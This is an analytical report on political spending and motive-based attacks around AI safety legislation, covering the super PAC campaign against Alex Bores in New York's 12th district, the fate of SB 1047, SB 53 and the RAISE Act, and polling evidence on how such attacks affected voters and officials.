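Vlasto had advised the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* reports that Leading the Future hoped to repeat the cryptocurrency industry's success in 2024, when crypto super PACs spent more than $130 million and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that such spending is partly about "sending a signal". He said Leading the Future's signal was that a politician who pushes AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target.

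On November 17, 2025, while the RAISE Act awaited the governor's signature, the group named Bores as its first target. Its leaders accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation", according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025). Bores wrote in a campaign article for *The Nation*, *Alex Bores* (2026), that the group had pledged at least $10 million and that its founders wanted to "make an example" of him.

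Vlasto soon accused Bores of acting as a tool of the effective altruism movement, according to Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Bores replied that his opponents seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman". Some effective altruists did donate to Bores and urged others to do the same, and the safety group Encode had campaigned for his bill. But a politician can agree with a movement without taking instructions from it, and Weigel's article gives no evidence that Bores took any. Bores also had strong support from organized labor, including the New York State AFL-CIO, as The Nation (2026) reported, and unions had their own reasons to want limits on AI.

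### What the ads said

The known attacks on Bores fall into four groups.

| Message | Known examples | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| The RAISE Act and AI regulation | First ad, December 2025; mailers | Nearly $120,000 for the ad |
| His work at Palantir, a contractor for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | Television and digital ad, January 2026 | $326,000 by late January |
| Corporate backing, especially Anthropic's | "Bought and sold" ad, June 2026; Vlasto's comments to reporters | Not reported separately |
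| Effective altruist or "doomer" supporters | Vlasto's comments to reporters, November 2025 and January 2026 | No ad with a reported cost |

City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) reports the costs of Think Big's first two ads. The Palantir ad accounted for about 73% of the $446,000 the group had spent on the two. That $446,000 was less than 6% of what Think Big eventually spent against Bores, so the 73% share gives little idea of how the group divided its total spending among messages. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which draws on federal filings, shows how much each committee spent for or against him but does not sort the spending by message.

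Some of the mailers and ads discussed policy, describing Bores as anti-AI and pro-regulation and highlighting his authorship of the RAISE Act, according to The Verge Today. Bores's campaign complained that other mailers used insults from arguments about AI on X, so some voters may have seen the word "doomer" in print. But the campaign had an interest in making its opponents look strange.

Vlasto said in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) that the group brought up ICE because it was "going to be a potent issue" in a Democratic primary, and that the group would run whichever campaign was most effective. ICE raids and a fatal shooting by ICE agents in Minnesota were leading the news at the time. His choice suggests that he expected Democratic voters to care more about deportations than about effective altruism, even though he had brought up the movement with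 a reporter two months earlier.

In a January statement to City & State, he said the RAISE Act would give oversight of AI to "Albany bureaucrats" to appease Bores's "ideologically motivated doomer supporters". The statement combined an objection to the law's content, state oversight of AI, with an attack on the motives behind it.

### The Palantir claim

The January ad claimed that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE". Its narrator added that "ICE is powered by Bores' tech", according to Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*. Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter that called the ad's claims false and defamatory.

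City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026) gives the most detailed account of his time at Palantir. Bores joined as a data scientist in November 2014 and left in March 2019, when he was one of a few people leading the company's work for the federal government. Palantir worked for ICE throughout that period. Bores said he never worked on the ICE contract and that his contracts were with other agencies, such as the Department of Justice and Veterans Affairs. His campaign said he had turned down a request to include immigration work in the Justice Department contract. City & State found no evidence that ICE used software Bores had built, so the claim that ICE runs on his technology is unsupported.

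Bores's own account has weak points too. He said in 2022 that he quit when Palantir decided to renew the contract without safeguards he had recommended, but the renewal came in August 2019, five months after he left. His campaign said he had expected the renewal. By the time he left, critics had been publicly raising concerns about the contract for two years, and he had already lined up another job. A voter who cared about immigration enforcement could fairly hold this against him.

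Bores and his allies pointed out that Lonsdale, whose company the ad attacked, was helping to fund the wider effort. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, not to Think Big. Five current and former Palantir employees told *Fast Company* they considered the campaign opportunistic, according to Briefly's *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores*. They may be right, but the sponsors' hypocrisy would not make a claim about Bores false. The stronger objections are that the ad went beyond the evidence and was irrelevant to whether AI developers should publish safety plans.

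### "Bought and sold"

Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five commercials in one break during a televised debate in early June were about Bores. In the first, Think Big claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. Vlasto named Anthropic as the main buyer, saying that it, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Bores's rivals took up the charge. Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family who was also running, told him he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic" (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*).

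By June the claim was largely right about where the money came from. The main committee supporting Bores was Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network. In the second quarter it received nearly $10 million from Public First Action, a nonprofit that Anthropic had given $20 million earlier in the year. Another $3.3 million came from a sister super PAC. Dario Amodei gave that super PAC $1 million, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together contributed more than $2 million, Axios reported. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million through his own super PAC.

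Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Public First, denied that it was Anthropic's tool. He told Brown and colleagues that it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic's $20 million arrived. By his figures, Anthropic supplied 40% of the first $50 million. Vlasto was also right to speak of "dark money", because a nonprofit like Public First Action does not generally have to name its donors. Brown and colleagues do not name the organizations that gave the $30 million. If it came partly from groups with ties to effective altruism, Vlasto's earlier charge would have some basis as a description of Bores's financial support.

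The timing is evidence against the claim that this money bought Bores's views. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, when Anthropic had not endorsed it and Jack Clark was criticizing it. Public First's Democratic arm announced $450,000 in spending for Bores in February 2026, after the other side had spent $1.1 million against him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Larsen said his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats" to make examples of candidates. Leading the Future therefore helped attract the money that it later cited against Bores. He might still have felt indebted to Anthropic once in Congress, which is a reasonable concern about any politician with such generous supporters.

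Anthropic's employees also gave directly to Bores's campaign. Transformer counts $186,000 from them, around 5% of what the campaign had raised by early June. It also counts $57,500 from employees of OpenAI, whose president was funding the attacks.

That detail doesn't fit well with the common description of the race as a fight between two companies. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026), Molly White, an independent researcher who criticizes the technology industry, said the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The description is more accurate for Anthropic, which gave its own money, than for OpenAI, which was linked to the other side through Brockman and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz.

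The industry had set out to overwhelm Bores, but outside groups ended up spending more than twice as much for him as against him. In early March, the attacks on him had cost about $1.95 million and Public First had spent about $600,000 supporting him, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Around the start of June, his supporters were ahead by $5.5 million to $4.2 million. By Rogelberg's count, his supporters spent $19 million in the end and his opponents spent $8 million.

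### Motive attacks from Bores's side

Bores's supporters also ran ads about their opponents' motives. In an ad during the same debate break, a robotic voice introduced itself as "the AI super PAC funded by Trump's megadonors". Wimbish reported that Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded by Democratic organizers and backed by tech workers, spent $250,000 on two videos about how much AI billionaires wanted to stop Bores.

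These ads had a factual basis, since Brockman and other donors to Leading the Future had also given heavily to Trump. A Manhattan Democrat might reasonably want to know about those donations, but they are not evidence that the RAISE Act is a good law.

Bores took the argument further in his *Nation* article, where he recalled Franklin Roosevelt welcoming the hatred of the rich and called Leading the Future's spending "a credential". The spending did show that the group considered him a threat to its goals. But to decide whether those goals were bad, voters would still need to know what Bores wanted Congress to do.

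### Build American AI's paid influencers

Meanwhile, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, was trying to reach people who might not trust an industry ad. It began in November 2025 by running conventional 30-second ads to urge lawmakers to set national AI standards under which American companies could win.

The journalist Taylor Lorenz then reported in *WIRED* on a less open effort, in which viewers would not have learned who had paid for the videos they saw. In April 2026 a marketing agency called SM4 started offering lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI on TikTok and Instagram, according to *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article that summarizes her findings. Build American AI supplied the brief. Its sample scripts described China stealing American jobs, and one ended with the line "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" The agency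 wanted influencers with left-of-center audiences, especially women who posted about family and lifestyle.

The scripts did not mention Bores or attack anyone's motives, but Leading the Future's nonprofit planned to hide its role from viewers while Leading the Future was accusing Bores's supporters of using dark money. The description of the offer does not show how many influencers accepted it or how many people watched.

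Critics also overstated their case. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) names OpenAI and Palantir as funders in its headline. Most reporting on the network connects the two companies to it through donations to Leading the Future by Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, rather than by the companies themselves.

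### Explanations for the result

Lasher won the June 23 primary with 38.9% of the vote to Bores's 34.9%, and Schlossberg came a distant third. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. In his concession, Bores said "the AI oligarchs" had "learned just how ready people are to push back" (WYSU, 2026).

Leading the Future failed if it wanted to keep supporters of the RAISE Act out of Congress, because Lasher had co-sponsored the law. He also favors a moratorium on building data centers. Carson had said before the vote that his side would "win either way". But Bores's defeat, whatever its cause, may have served Leading the Future if the group wanted to show politicians what happens to someone who leads on AI regulation. Public First had hoped to send the opposite message, which depended on Bores winning.

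The attacks could have decided the race. Bores lost to Lasher by 4,303 votes out of almost 108,000, so he would have won if about 2,150 of Lasher's voters, or 2% of all voters, had chosen him instead. An $8 million ad campaign could plausibly have changed that many votes.

But Lasher had other advantages. Nadler endorsed him on February 9, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)*, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind him. He already had a large lead in prediction markets in March. He also led among older voters, by 32% to 21% in a survey of likely voters aged 50 and over that AARP (2026) commissioned shortly before the election. Any of these advantages could explain his four-point margin. Kovacevich doubted that AI was a top priority for voters.

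Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the attacks had helped Bores. He said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in the single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had carried him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin also thought the group didn't celebrate Bores's defeat because it knew it was not responsible. This is weak evidence, because the winner had also sponsored the RAISE Act, so the group had little to celebrate.

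Calvin's argument is stronger if it concerns the decision to attack Bores and not the ads themselves. Being the industry's first target brought Bores national news coverage and millions of dollars from people like Larsen. Each ad could have lost him votes even if the campaign against him helped him overall. Some of the help may also have hurt him, since $19 million from wealthy technology donors made it easier for his rivals to call him a pawn. The Verge Today asked whether corporate support was a liability even if it came from the "good guys" of AI.

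### What the polls can show

The earliest published polls of these candidates date from February 2026, about two months after the first ad, so there is no published polling to confirm that Bores was in single digits before the attacks. All figures below are percentages, and every firm except Emerson College Polling was a Democratic pollster.

| Dates in 2026 | Pollster | Bores | Lasher | Undecided |
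|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 4–9 | Schoen Cooperman | 9 | 8 | 33 |
| February 22–25 | Schoen Cooperman, for Leading the Future | 11 | 6 | 36 |
| February 26–27 | Public Policy Polling, for Public First | 20 | 19 | 30 |
| February 25–March 2 | GQR, for candidate George Conway | 11 | 11 | 33 |
| March 9–13 | Hart Research | 19 | 14 | 28 |
| April 16–22 | Honan Strategy Group | 19 | 28 | 23 |
| May 6–9 | Hart Research | 21 | 20 | 28 |
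| May 11–15 | Tavern Research | 20 | 16 | 28 |
| May 12–14 | GQR | 26 | 23 | None listed |
| May 16–17 | Emerson College | 20 | 22 | 32 |
| June 23 | Result | 34.9 | 38.9 | |

Polls for the two super PAC networks in late February differed by nine points on Bores's support. When the networks later shared the results with Transformer, each claimed to be influencing the race. If both polls had been simple random samples, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The pollsters probably differed in whom they counted as a likely voter or in how they asked the question. Someone who compared the lower February figure with a higher one from March could mistake a difference between pollsters for a surge in support.

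Comparing polls by the same firm is safer. In Hart's polls, Bores went from 19% in March to 21% in May, well within the margin of error, while Lasher rose from 14% to 20%. In GQR's polls, Bores rose from 11% to 26%, but the second poll listed no undecided voters, so part of the increase may come from people GQR had earlier counted as undecided.

Hart Research Associates' March poll, *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026), also found that 53% of 404 likely voters had seen or heard nothing about Bores in the past few weeks, after almost $2 million of attack ads. Another 20% had seen or heard mostly negative things about him, and 14% mostly positive. Bores was better known than Lasher, but only the negative views accounted for the difference. While 37% had a positive view of each man, 17% had a negative view of Bores, compared with 6% for Lasher. The gap in negative views is the best polling evidence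 that the attacks did some damage.

In the same survey, however, Bores led Lasher by 38% to 24% among voters familiar with all four major candidates. Voters who follow politics closely may have liked Bores for reasons unrelated to the ads, or the attacks may have made some of them curious about him, but the survey included no question about their reasons.

Emerson's mid-May poll had Lasher ahead by two points, and he won by four. Between that poll and the vote, Lasher gained about 17 points and Bores about 15 as undecided voters made up their minds, and Bores's supporters heavily outspent his attackers. The gap may have stayed stable because the ads had little effect, or because the attacks, the ads supporting Bores and Bloomberg's money largely canceled out. To separate these effects, a researcher would need to show each message to randomly chosen voters and compare their choices with those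 of similar voters who had not seen it.

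## Effects on votes, vetoes and signatures

The super PAC that targeted Alex Bores did not exist when New York's legislature passed his bill, so its ads cannot have changed any votes on it. Other cases are harder to judge, because officials heard attacks on motives, objections to the bills' content and appeals from local employers at the same time.

Three kinds of evidence might show that the attacks influenced lawmakers. Lawmakers would mention a bill's backers when explaining their decisions. Support would fall soon after the attacks began. Sponsors would change the bill or their coalition to answer the charges, perhaps by dropping a controversial group or adding rules on conflicts of interest. Even then, the attacks would have to explain these changes better than party loyalty, the bill's text or lobbying over costs.

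Officials' stated reasons can mislead about whether these attacks influenced their decisions. A governor who distrusts a bill's donors may cite innovation instead. A lawmaker can also repeat an attack without acting on it, as Ted Cruz did when he complained about "rent-seeking" but still negotiated a safety bill.

| Date | Vote | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 21, 2024 | SB 1047, California Senate | 32 | 1 |
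| August 28, 2024 | SB 1047 as amended, California Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| August 29, 2024 | SB 1047 as amended, California Senate | 30 | 9 |
| June 2025 | RAISE Act, New York Senate | 58 | 1 |
| June 2025 | RAISE Act, New York Assembly | 119 | 22 |
| July 1, 2025 | Removing the moratorium on state AI laws, US Senate | 99 | 1 |
| September 13, 2025 | SB 53, final vote in the California Senate | 29 | 8 |

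Some reports give slightly different totals for SB 1047 because California legislators can add their votes after the presiding officer announces a result. For example, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the final Senate vote as 29–9.

### SB 1047 in the legislature

SB 1047 met almost no opposition in its first Senate vote, but the Assembly vote was close. CalMatters' *Assembly Floor* (2024), a transcript of the session, shows the presiding officer calling for votes eight times, compared with three for most bills that day. He closed the roll at 41–9, when the bill had just enough votes to pass the 80-seat chamber. Seven more members on each side then added their votes.

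The final roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists nine Republicans and seven Democrats against the bill. Two Republicans voted for it. Another 15 members did not vote, two of them absent because of illness. A bill needs 41 votes however many members take part, so not voting has much the same effect as voting no, and it spares a member from explaining the choice.

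Opposition to the bill grew between May and August, when critics such as Garry Tan were mocking its ties to effective altruism. But Google, Meta, OpenAI and startup groups were campaigning against the bill's contents during the same months, so either the mockery or the campaigning could have caused the increase.

The floor debate gives little sign that the attacks mattered. All five members who spoke supported the bill. Steve Bennett, who presented it for Wiener, ended by answering seven opposition arguments: that the bill would stifle innovation, favor big technology companies, create unreasonable liability, be too vague, ban open-source models, regulate models when it should regulate their uses, and deal with a matter that belonged to Congress. The second is a claim about regulatory capture, but it concerns the bill's effects rather than its supporters' motives, and Bennett answered it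 by pointing to the $100 million cost threshold and the public computing cluster for startups. He said nothing about donors or doomers, which suggests that he did not think those charges were losing him votes.

Another supporter, Jim Wood, said that some colleagues "have been lobbied" to wait for the federal government. Al Muratsuchi said he took notice when one of the "godfathers of AI" called the technology a potential existential threat to humanity. He had also met one of the bill's sponsors and asked about the risk that developers would leave California. He voted yes, partly because of the fear that opponents ridiculed as doomerism.

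Some companies also kept attacks on motives out of their lobbying, where insulting a legislator's allies could lose a vote. Yann LeCun of Meta had blamed "delusional think-tanks" for the bill, but Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the Los Angeles Times editorial board that the company was "aligned" with Wiener's goals, according to the newspaper's article *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). McKinley objected to the bill's effect on innovation, especially in open source.

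The amendments of August 15 dealt with objections to the bill's contents. Wiener dropped the planned state division, removed the penalty of perjury for false statements to the state, and relaxed the legal standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" in preventing critical harm. Anthropic had asked in July for the bill to focus on companies that caused catastrophes instead of enforcement before any harm, and Wiener said he had taken its concerns into account. Russell Wald of Stanford's AI institute complained that the changes were "more about optics than substance" and would appease a couple of leading companies without helping academics or open-source developers.

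One attack on motives did get a visible response from a sponsor. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gave up about $20 million of equity in an AI company after critics called it a conflict of interest, according to Astral Codex Ten, the blog of Scott Alexander, a writer who supported the bill. Hendrycks had no similar way to resolve the charge that he was a doomer.

The legislature passed the bill despite the attacks, so they probably did not change the outcome there. They may have encouraged some members to oppose the bill or not vote, but nothing in the debate or the amendments shows this.

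### Pelosi and the other members of Congress

On August 15 eight Democrats from California's delegation in the House of Representatives asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They included Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, whose districts cover parts of Silicon Valley. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" in a statement the next day.

Senior Democrats were unusually public in opposing a state bill by a member of their own party. Their opposition meant Newsom could veto the bill without seeming to side only with companies.

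Their public arguments concerned the bill's contents and California's economy. Earlier that month, Lofgren had written to Wiener that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Her objection resembles the "doomer" charge because it treats fear of extinction as the reason for the bill. But she was criticizing the bill's priorities, not its supporters' motives, and Wiener could have answered by changing those priorities or defending the list of harms in the text.

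According to an article that Astral Codex Ten quotes, both the congressional letter and Pelosi's statement cited Fei-Fei Li's essay criticizing the bill's contents. Pelosi described Li as one of the world's top AI thinkers. Neither document mentioned that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's company. Supporters of the bill responded by questioning Li's interests.

Supporters of the bill also speculated about Pelosi's motives. Alexander relayed suggestions that she wanted to protect her investments in AI, or to weaken Wiener because he might compete with her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. He presented these theories as conspiratorial and offered no evidence that either motive affected her decision. He also gave a simpler explanation, that Pelosi represented San Francisco and had many friends and donors who invested in technology.

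The letters probably influenced Newsom, but they contained almost no attacks on supporters' motives, so they are poor evidence that such attacks work.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

The veto message, Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, runs to three pages. Its reasons fall mostly under content.

| Kind of reason | What Newsom wrote |
|---|---|
| Content | The bill selects models by cost and computation, so it misses smaller models that may be just as dangerous and could give the public "a false sense of security". It ignores whether a system is used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. It applies strict standards even to a large system's basic functions. It lacks an empirical analysis of how AI is developing. |
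| Economic interest | California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The bill might curtail innovation that benefits the public. |
| Supporters' motives | None. |

Newsom rejected part of the argument made by people who attacked the bill's supporters. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". Like Pelosi, he called the bill "well-intentioned".

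If the attacks influenced Newsom, the clearest sign is his insistence on evidence. He contrasted the bill with policies "rooted in science and fact" and with laws he had signed on "specific, known risks". At a technology conference earlier that month, he had distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones and said he could not solve for everything. Hearing repeatedly that the bill's backers were doomers could have led him to talk this way, but so could reading Lofgren's letter or simply wanting better evidence before regulating a major industry.

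Senator Scott Wiener took the remark as an insult to the people who had helped write the bill. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, he called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". He also complained that Newsom's office had not offered these criticisms while there was still time to change the bill. If so, Newsom was less interested in fixing the bill than his message implied.

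There are other grounds for doubting that the message gives Newsom's real reasons. Alexander pointed out that almost nobody was asking for SB 1047 to cover smaller models. Opponents wanted assurance that it would not, and supporters were glad to give it. The stronger evidence is that Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. That bill also selects models by computation and applies its main duties to large companies without considering how their systems are used, so those features alone cannot have been enough for him to reject a bill.

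Alexander offered a different explanation, citing anonymous supporters of the bill who said that Ron Conway, a wealthy technology investor, had lobbied Newsom against it. Conway had helped organize the industry against the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom and had given $200,000 to the campaign against the recall. Alexander also named Reid Hoffman and Tan as influential opponents of the bill.

These accounts warrant as much caution as the charges about effective altruist donors. Conway's money makes it plausible that Newsom took his calls, but it is not evidence of what they discussed or the reason for Newsom's decision. The sources had also just lost, and may have preferred to blame favors rather than consider that the governor might have thought their bill was flawed.

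Pressure from industry explains the veto better than attacks on motives do. Newsom mentioned the industry's importance at the start of his message, and large employers and members of Congress from his own party had asked him to reject the bill. The two influences could have overlapped, since Tan, who opposed the bill, mocked effective altruists in public and could have done the same in private. Such remarks may have made Newsom less willing to trust the sponsors, but objections to the bill's duties and concern for the industry would probably have led to a veto anyway.

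### What changed before SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a working group of experts would help the state develop rules for AI, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Its leaders were Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Supporters of SB 1047 were suspicious of Li's appointment because she had campaigned against the bill. Alexander compared Newsom's promise of better regulation to O. J. Simpson's vow to find the real killer.

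He was too pessimistic. The group published its final report on June 17, 2025. According to *What They Are Saying*, a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the group found that evidence had grown since its March draft that AI could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that people could lose control of AI. The group recommended a "trust, but verify" approach but did not endorse any particular bill.

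Wiener then rewrote SB 53 based on the report's advice on transparency. The bill left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, yearly audits and release ban, and it created no new liability for harm caused by AI.

Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047 who had accused effective altruists of shaping it, had suggested something similar the day after the veto. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argued that the bill had tried to do too much. He noted that, besides imposing duties on AI developers, it required data centers to identify their customers, a provision that had received little public discussion. He proposed splitting the bill into smaller ones on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. Though suspicious of the AI safety movement's donors, he was evidently still willing to consider its ideas, and he called the movement "a long-term friend"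 of people who want technological progress.

The two California bills allow a rough comparison. They had the same author, went to the same governor, and shared two of their three sponsoring groups. Each bill's third sponsor had ties to effective altruism. In 2025 opponents still made the charge about donors, and Anthropic's endorsement gave them more reason to allege regulatory capture. If the supporters' identity had been the main obstacle in 2024, it should have remained one in 2025.

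Support in the Senate hardly changed, with 30 votes for the final version of SB 1047 and 29 for SB 53. The main differences between the bills were the duties they imposed and the governor's decision, and the change in duties is a good explanation for the change in his decision.

By then Newsom also had a report from experts he had chosen, which made it harder to describe the bill as a donors' project. Industry opposition had weakened, the federal moratorium had failed that summer, and Congress had passed no rules of its own. The attacks of 2024 might have contributed indirectly to the milder bill, if they made Wiener and Newsom want advice from a source with no link to effective altruism. But Newsom could also have wanted outside advice because the experts he had heard from disagreed.

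The attacks very probably did not decide the outcome of SB 53. They may have made the working group more useful to the bill's supporters, but the record contains no direct evidence of that.

### Hochul and the RAISE Act

New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, so Leading the Future's campaign could have affected only what Governor Kathy Hochul did with the bill.

The technology industry lobbied Hochul in the months after the June vote, and she asked for milder terms. On December 19 she signed the bill as passed, after legislative leaders had agreed to replace much of it the following year. Such changes, known in New York as chapter amendments, let a governor negotiate the final text of a law after both chambers have voted.

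The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. But the bill's sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and the state is to set up an office to oversee developers.

These changes closely match what the industry wanted, as companies had objected to the release ban and to the prospect of different rules in each state. Announcing the law, Hochul said it built on California's framework and created a common standard for the country's leading technology states. That explanation is plausible, because SB 53 had become law less than three months before and several large companies had accepted it.

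The timing gives little reason to think that attacks on motives influenced Hochul. She signed the bill about a month after the super PAC Leading the Future first attacked Bores over it. A veto would have looked like a victory for the super PAC, while signing gave Bores a law he could campaign on. President Trump had also signed his executive order against state AI laws eight days before, which gave a Democratic governor another reason not to back down completely.

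The super PAC's money could have influenced Governor Hochul even if its accusations did not. She was about to run for reelection and had just seen the group choose its first target. If that worried her, she was responding to the threat of spending, which would have worried her just as much without any mention of doomers. Lobbying over the bill's content probably did the most to weaken the RAISE Act, and attacks on its supporters' motives are unlikely to have added much.

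### Congress and the moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed its budget bill, including the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, by a single vote. Cruz's version in the Senate tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. Republican governors and attorneys general objected that it would take away the states' power to protect their residents.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions for laws on children's safety and artists' likenesses. She abandoned the deal a day later, saying the language could let "Big Tech" go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". On July 1 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

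The senators were less united than the margin suggests. Once the compromise had collapsed and the moratorium was sure to lose, its supporters had little to gain from voting for it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. The dispute was also mostly about children, artists and the powers of the states, not the duties of frontier developers. The vote shows that opponents of state regulation could not rely on party loyalty, but it provides little evidence about whether accusations against effective altruists work.

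Suspicion of the people who wanted less regulation had the most effect in that debate. Blackburn's complaint about "Big Tech" was partly an attack on motives, although senators could also argue about the text of the exceptions in the compromise.

Supporters of preemption failed again later that year, when they tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. A draft of Trump's executive order, leaked in November, criticized SB 53 for relying on speculation about catastrophic risk. The order he signed in December dropped that passage and used Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as its main example. The White House apparently expected a complaint about ideological bias in AI to be more persuasive than one about speculative risks, though its lawyers may also have thought Colorado's law was easier to challenge.

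Attacks on effective altruists became much more common in September 2026, but they did not stop members of Congress from proposing stricter bills over the next three months. The attacks might have made it harder to recruit Republicans. None of the bills had reached a final vote by early December, so there is no federal roll call to test this against.

### The White House and the Utah bill

Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah is the clearest known case of national officials trying to stop a state AI safety bill. In February 2026 the White House sent the Republican leader of the Utah Senate a short memo saying it was categorically opposed to the bill, which it called "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda.

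That language was a request for Utah's Republicans to follow the president's policy, not a detailed objection to the bill's contents or an attack on Fiefia's motives. An official who disliked one of the reporting duties could have asked for an amendment, but calling the bill "unfixable" ruled that out. The usual charges would also have fitted Fiefia poorly, since he was a Republican and former Google employee who presented the bill partly as a way to protect children.

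The bill did not become law. White House pressure is a likely reason, because the memo went to a leader who could influence which bills reached a vote in the Republican-controlled legislature. Bills also fail for ordinary reasons in a short session, so the memo may not have been the only cause. There is no sign that claims about doomers or donors played a part.

Fiefia suffered no obvious political harm. Axios reported that he won his state Senate primary in June 2026 after months of criticizing super PAC money and "tech oligarch" influence. His own campaign therefore relied partly on suspicion of his opponents' motives. He planned to keep working on AI policy.

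### Influence that leaves no public record

Roll calls and veto messages cover only bills that legislators introduced. An assemblymember who hears that sponsoring an AI safety bill will bring accusations of working for a cult may write a bill about housing instead. A committee chair can quietly decline to schedule a hearing, and a governor's aide can warn a sponsor to find different allies.

Officials receive some of these attacks privately. The memo about effective altruism that circulated in the White House in September 2026 became public only because journalists obtained it. It went to people who already opposed much AI regulation, so it may have changed few minds, but similar messages could have reached undecided legislators. Wood's remark about lobbying in the Assembly shows that members heard arguments that do not appear in the debate.

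More legislators were willing to propose safety bills after 2024, with new bills in New York, Illinois, Massachusetts, Utah and several other states, as well as in Congress. This is good evidence that fear of such attacks did not cause a general collapse in support. A smaller effect is still possible, because interest in AI was growing quickly and there might have been even more bills without the attacks.

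The attacks could also have led legislators to write milder bills. Most of the state laws that followed SB 1047 concentrated on transparency, perhaps because sponsors feared being called doomers. But sponsors had also seen Newsom veto a stronger bill and sign a weaker one, which would have been reason enough to copy the weaker one.

Researchers could learn more by interviewing legislators who considered a bill and dropped it, especially after they leave office. Emails obtained under public records laws could show whether staff discussed a sponsor's donors or only the cost of compliance. Comparing successive drafts with the dates of meetings would help show who asked for each change. Attacks on motives may have discouraged some legislators, but without such evidence there is no basis for estimating how many.

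## Effects on voters and public opinion

Researchers can test messages on voters directly, whereas legislators rarely explain what changed their minds. They could show a large sample of voters the same neutral description of a bill, then tell randomly chosen groups different things about its supporters: that donors linked to effective altruism fund the groups behind it, that its advocates are "doomers", or that Anthropic wants it. A comparison group would hear nothing about the supporters. Random assignment would let the researchers attribute a clear difference in support for the bill to the message.

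No public study appears to have tested how attacks on supporters' motives affect voters' opinions of any AI safety bill. Campaigns may have tested such messages privately, but they have not released any results.

A useful test of whether attacks on motives reduce support for a bill would need a large sample. Suppose 60% of people support a bill when they hear nothing about its backers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 55%, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group, or 6,000 for three messages and a comparison group. Detecting a drop to 50% would take only about 390 people per group. The test should also include a group that hears an objection to the bill's contents. Otherwise researchers could mistake the effect of criticism in general for an effect specific to attacks on motives.

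### Experiments on related questions

In 2018 the psychologist Ralph Barnes and colleagues published two experiments on personal attacks against scientists, one with 439 college students and one with 199 adults. Participants rated their attitudes toward scientific claims, some presented with criticism of the evidence and others with criticism of the scientist who made them. An allegation that the scientist had a conflict of interest lowered ratings of the claim about as much as criticism of the evidence or an allegation of fraud. Saying that the scientist had a poor education or did sloppy work made little difference.

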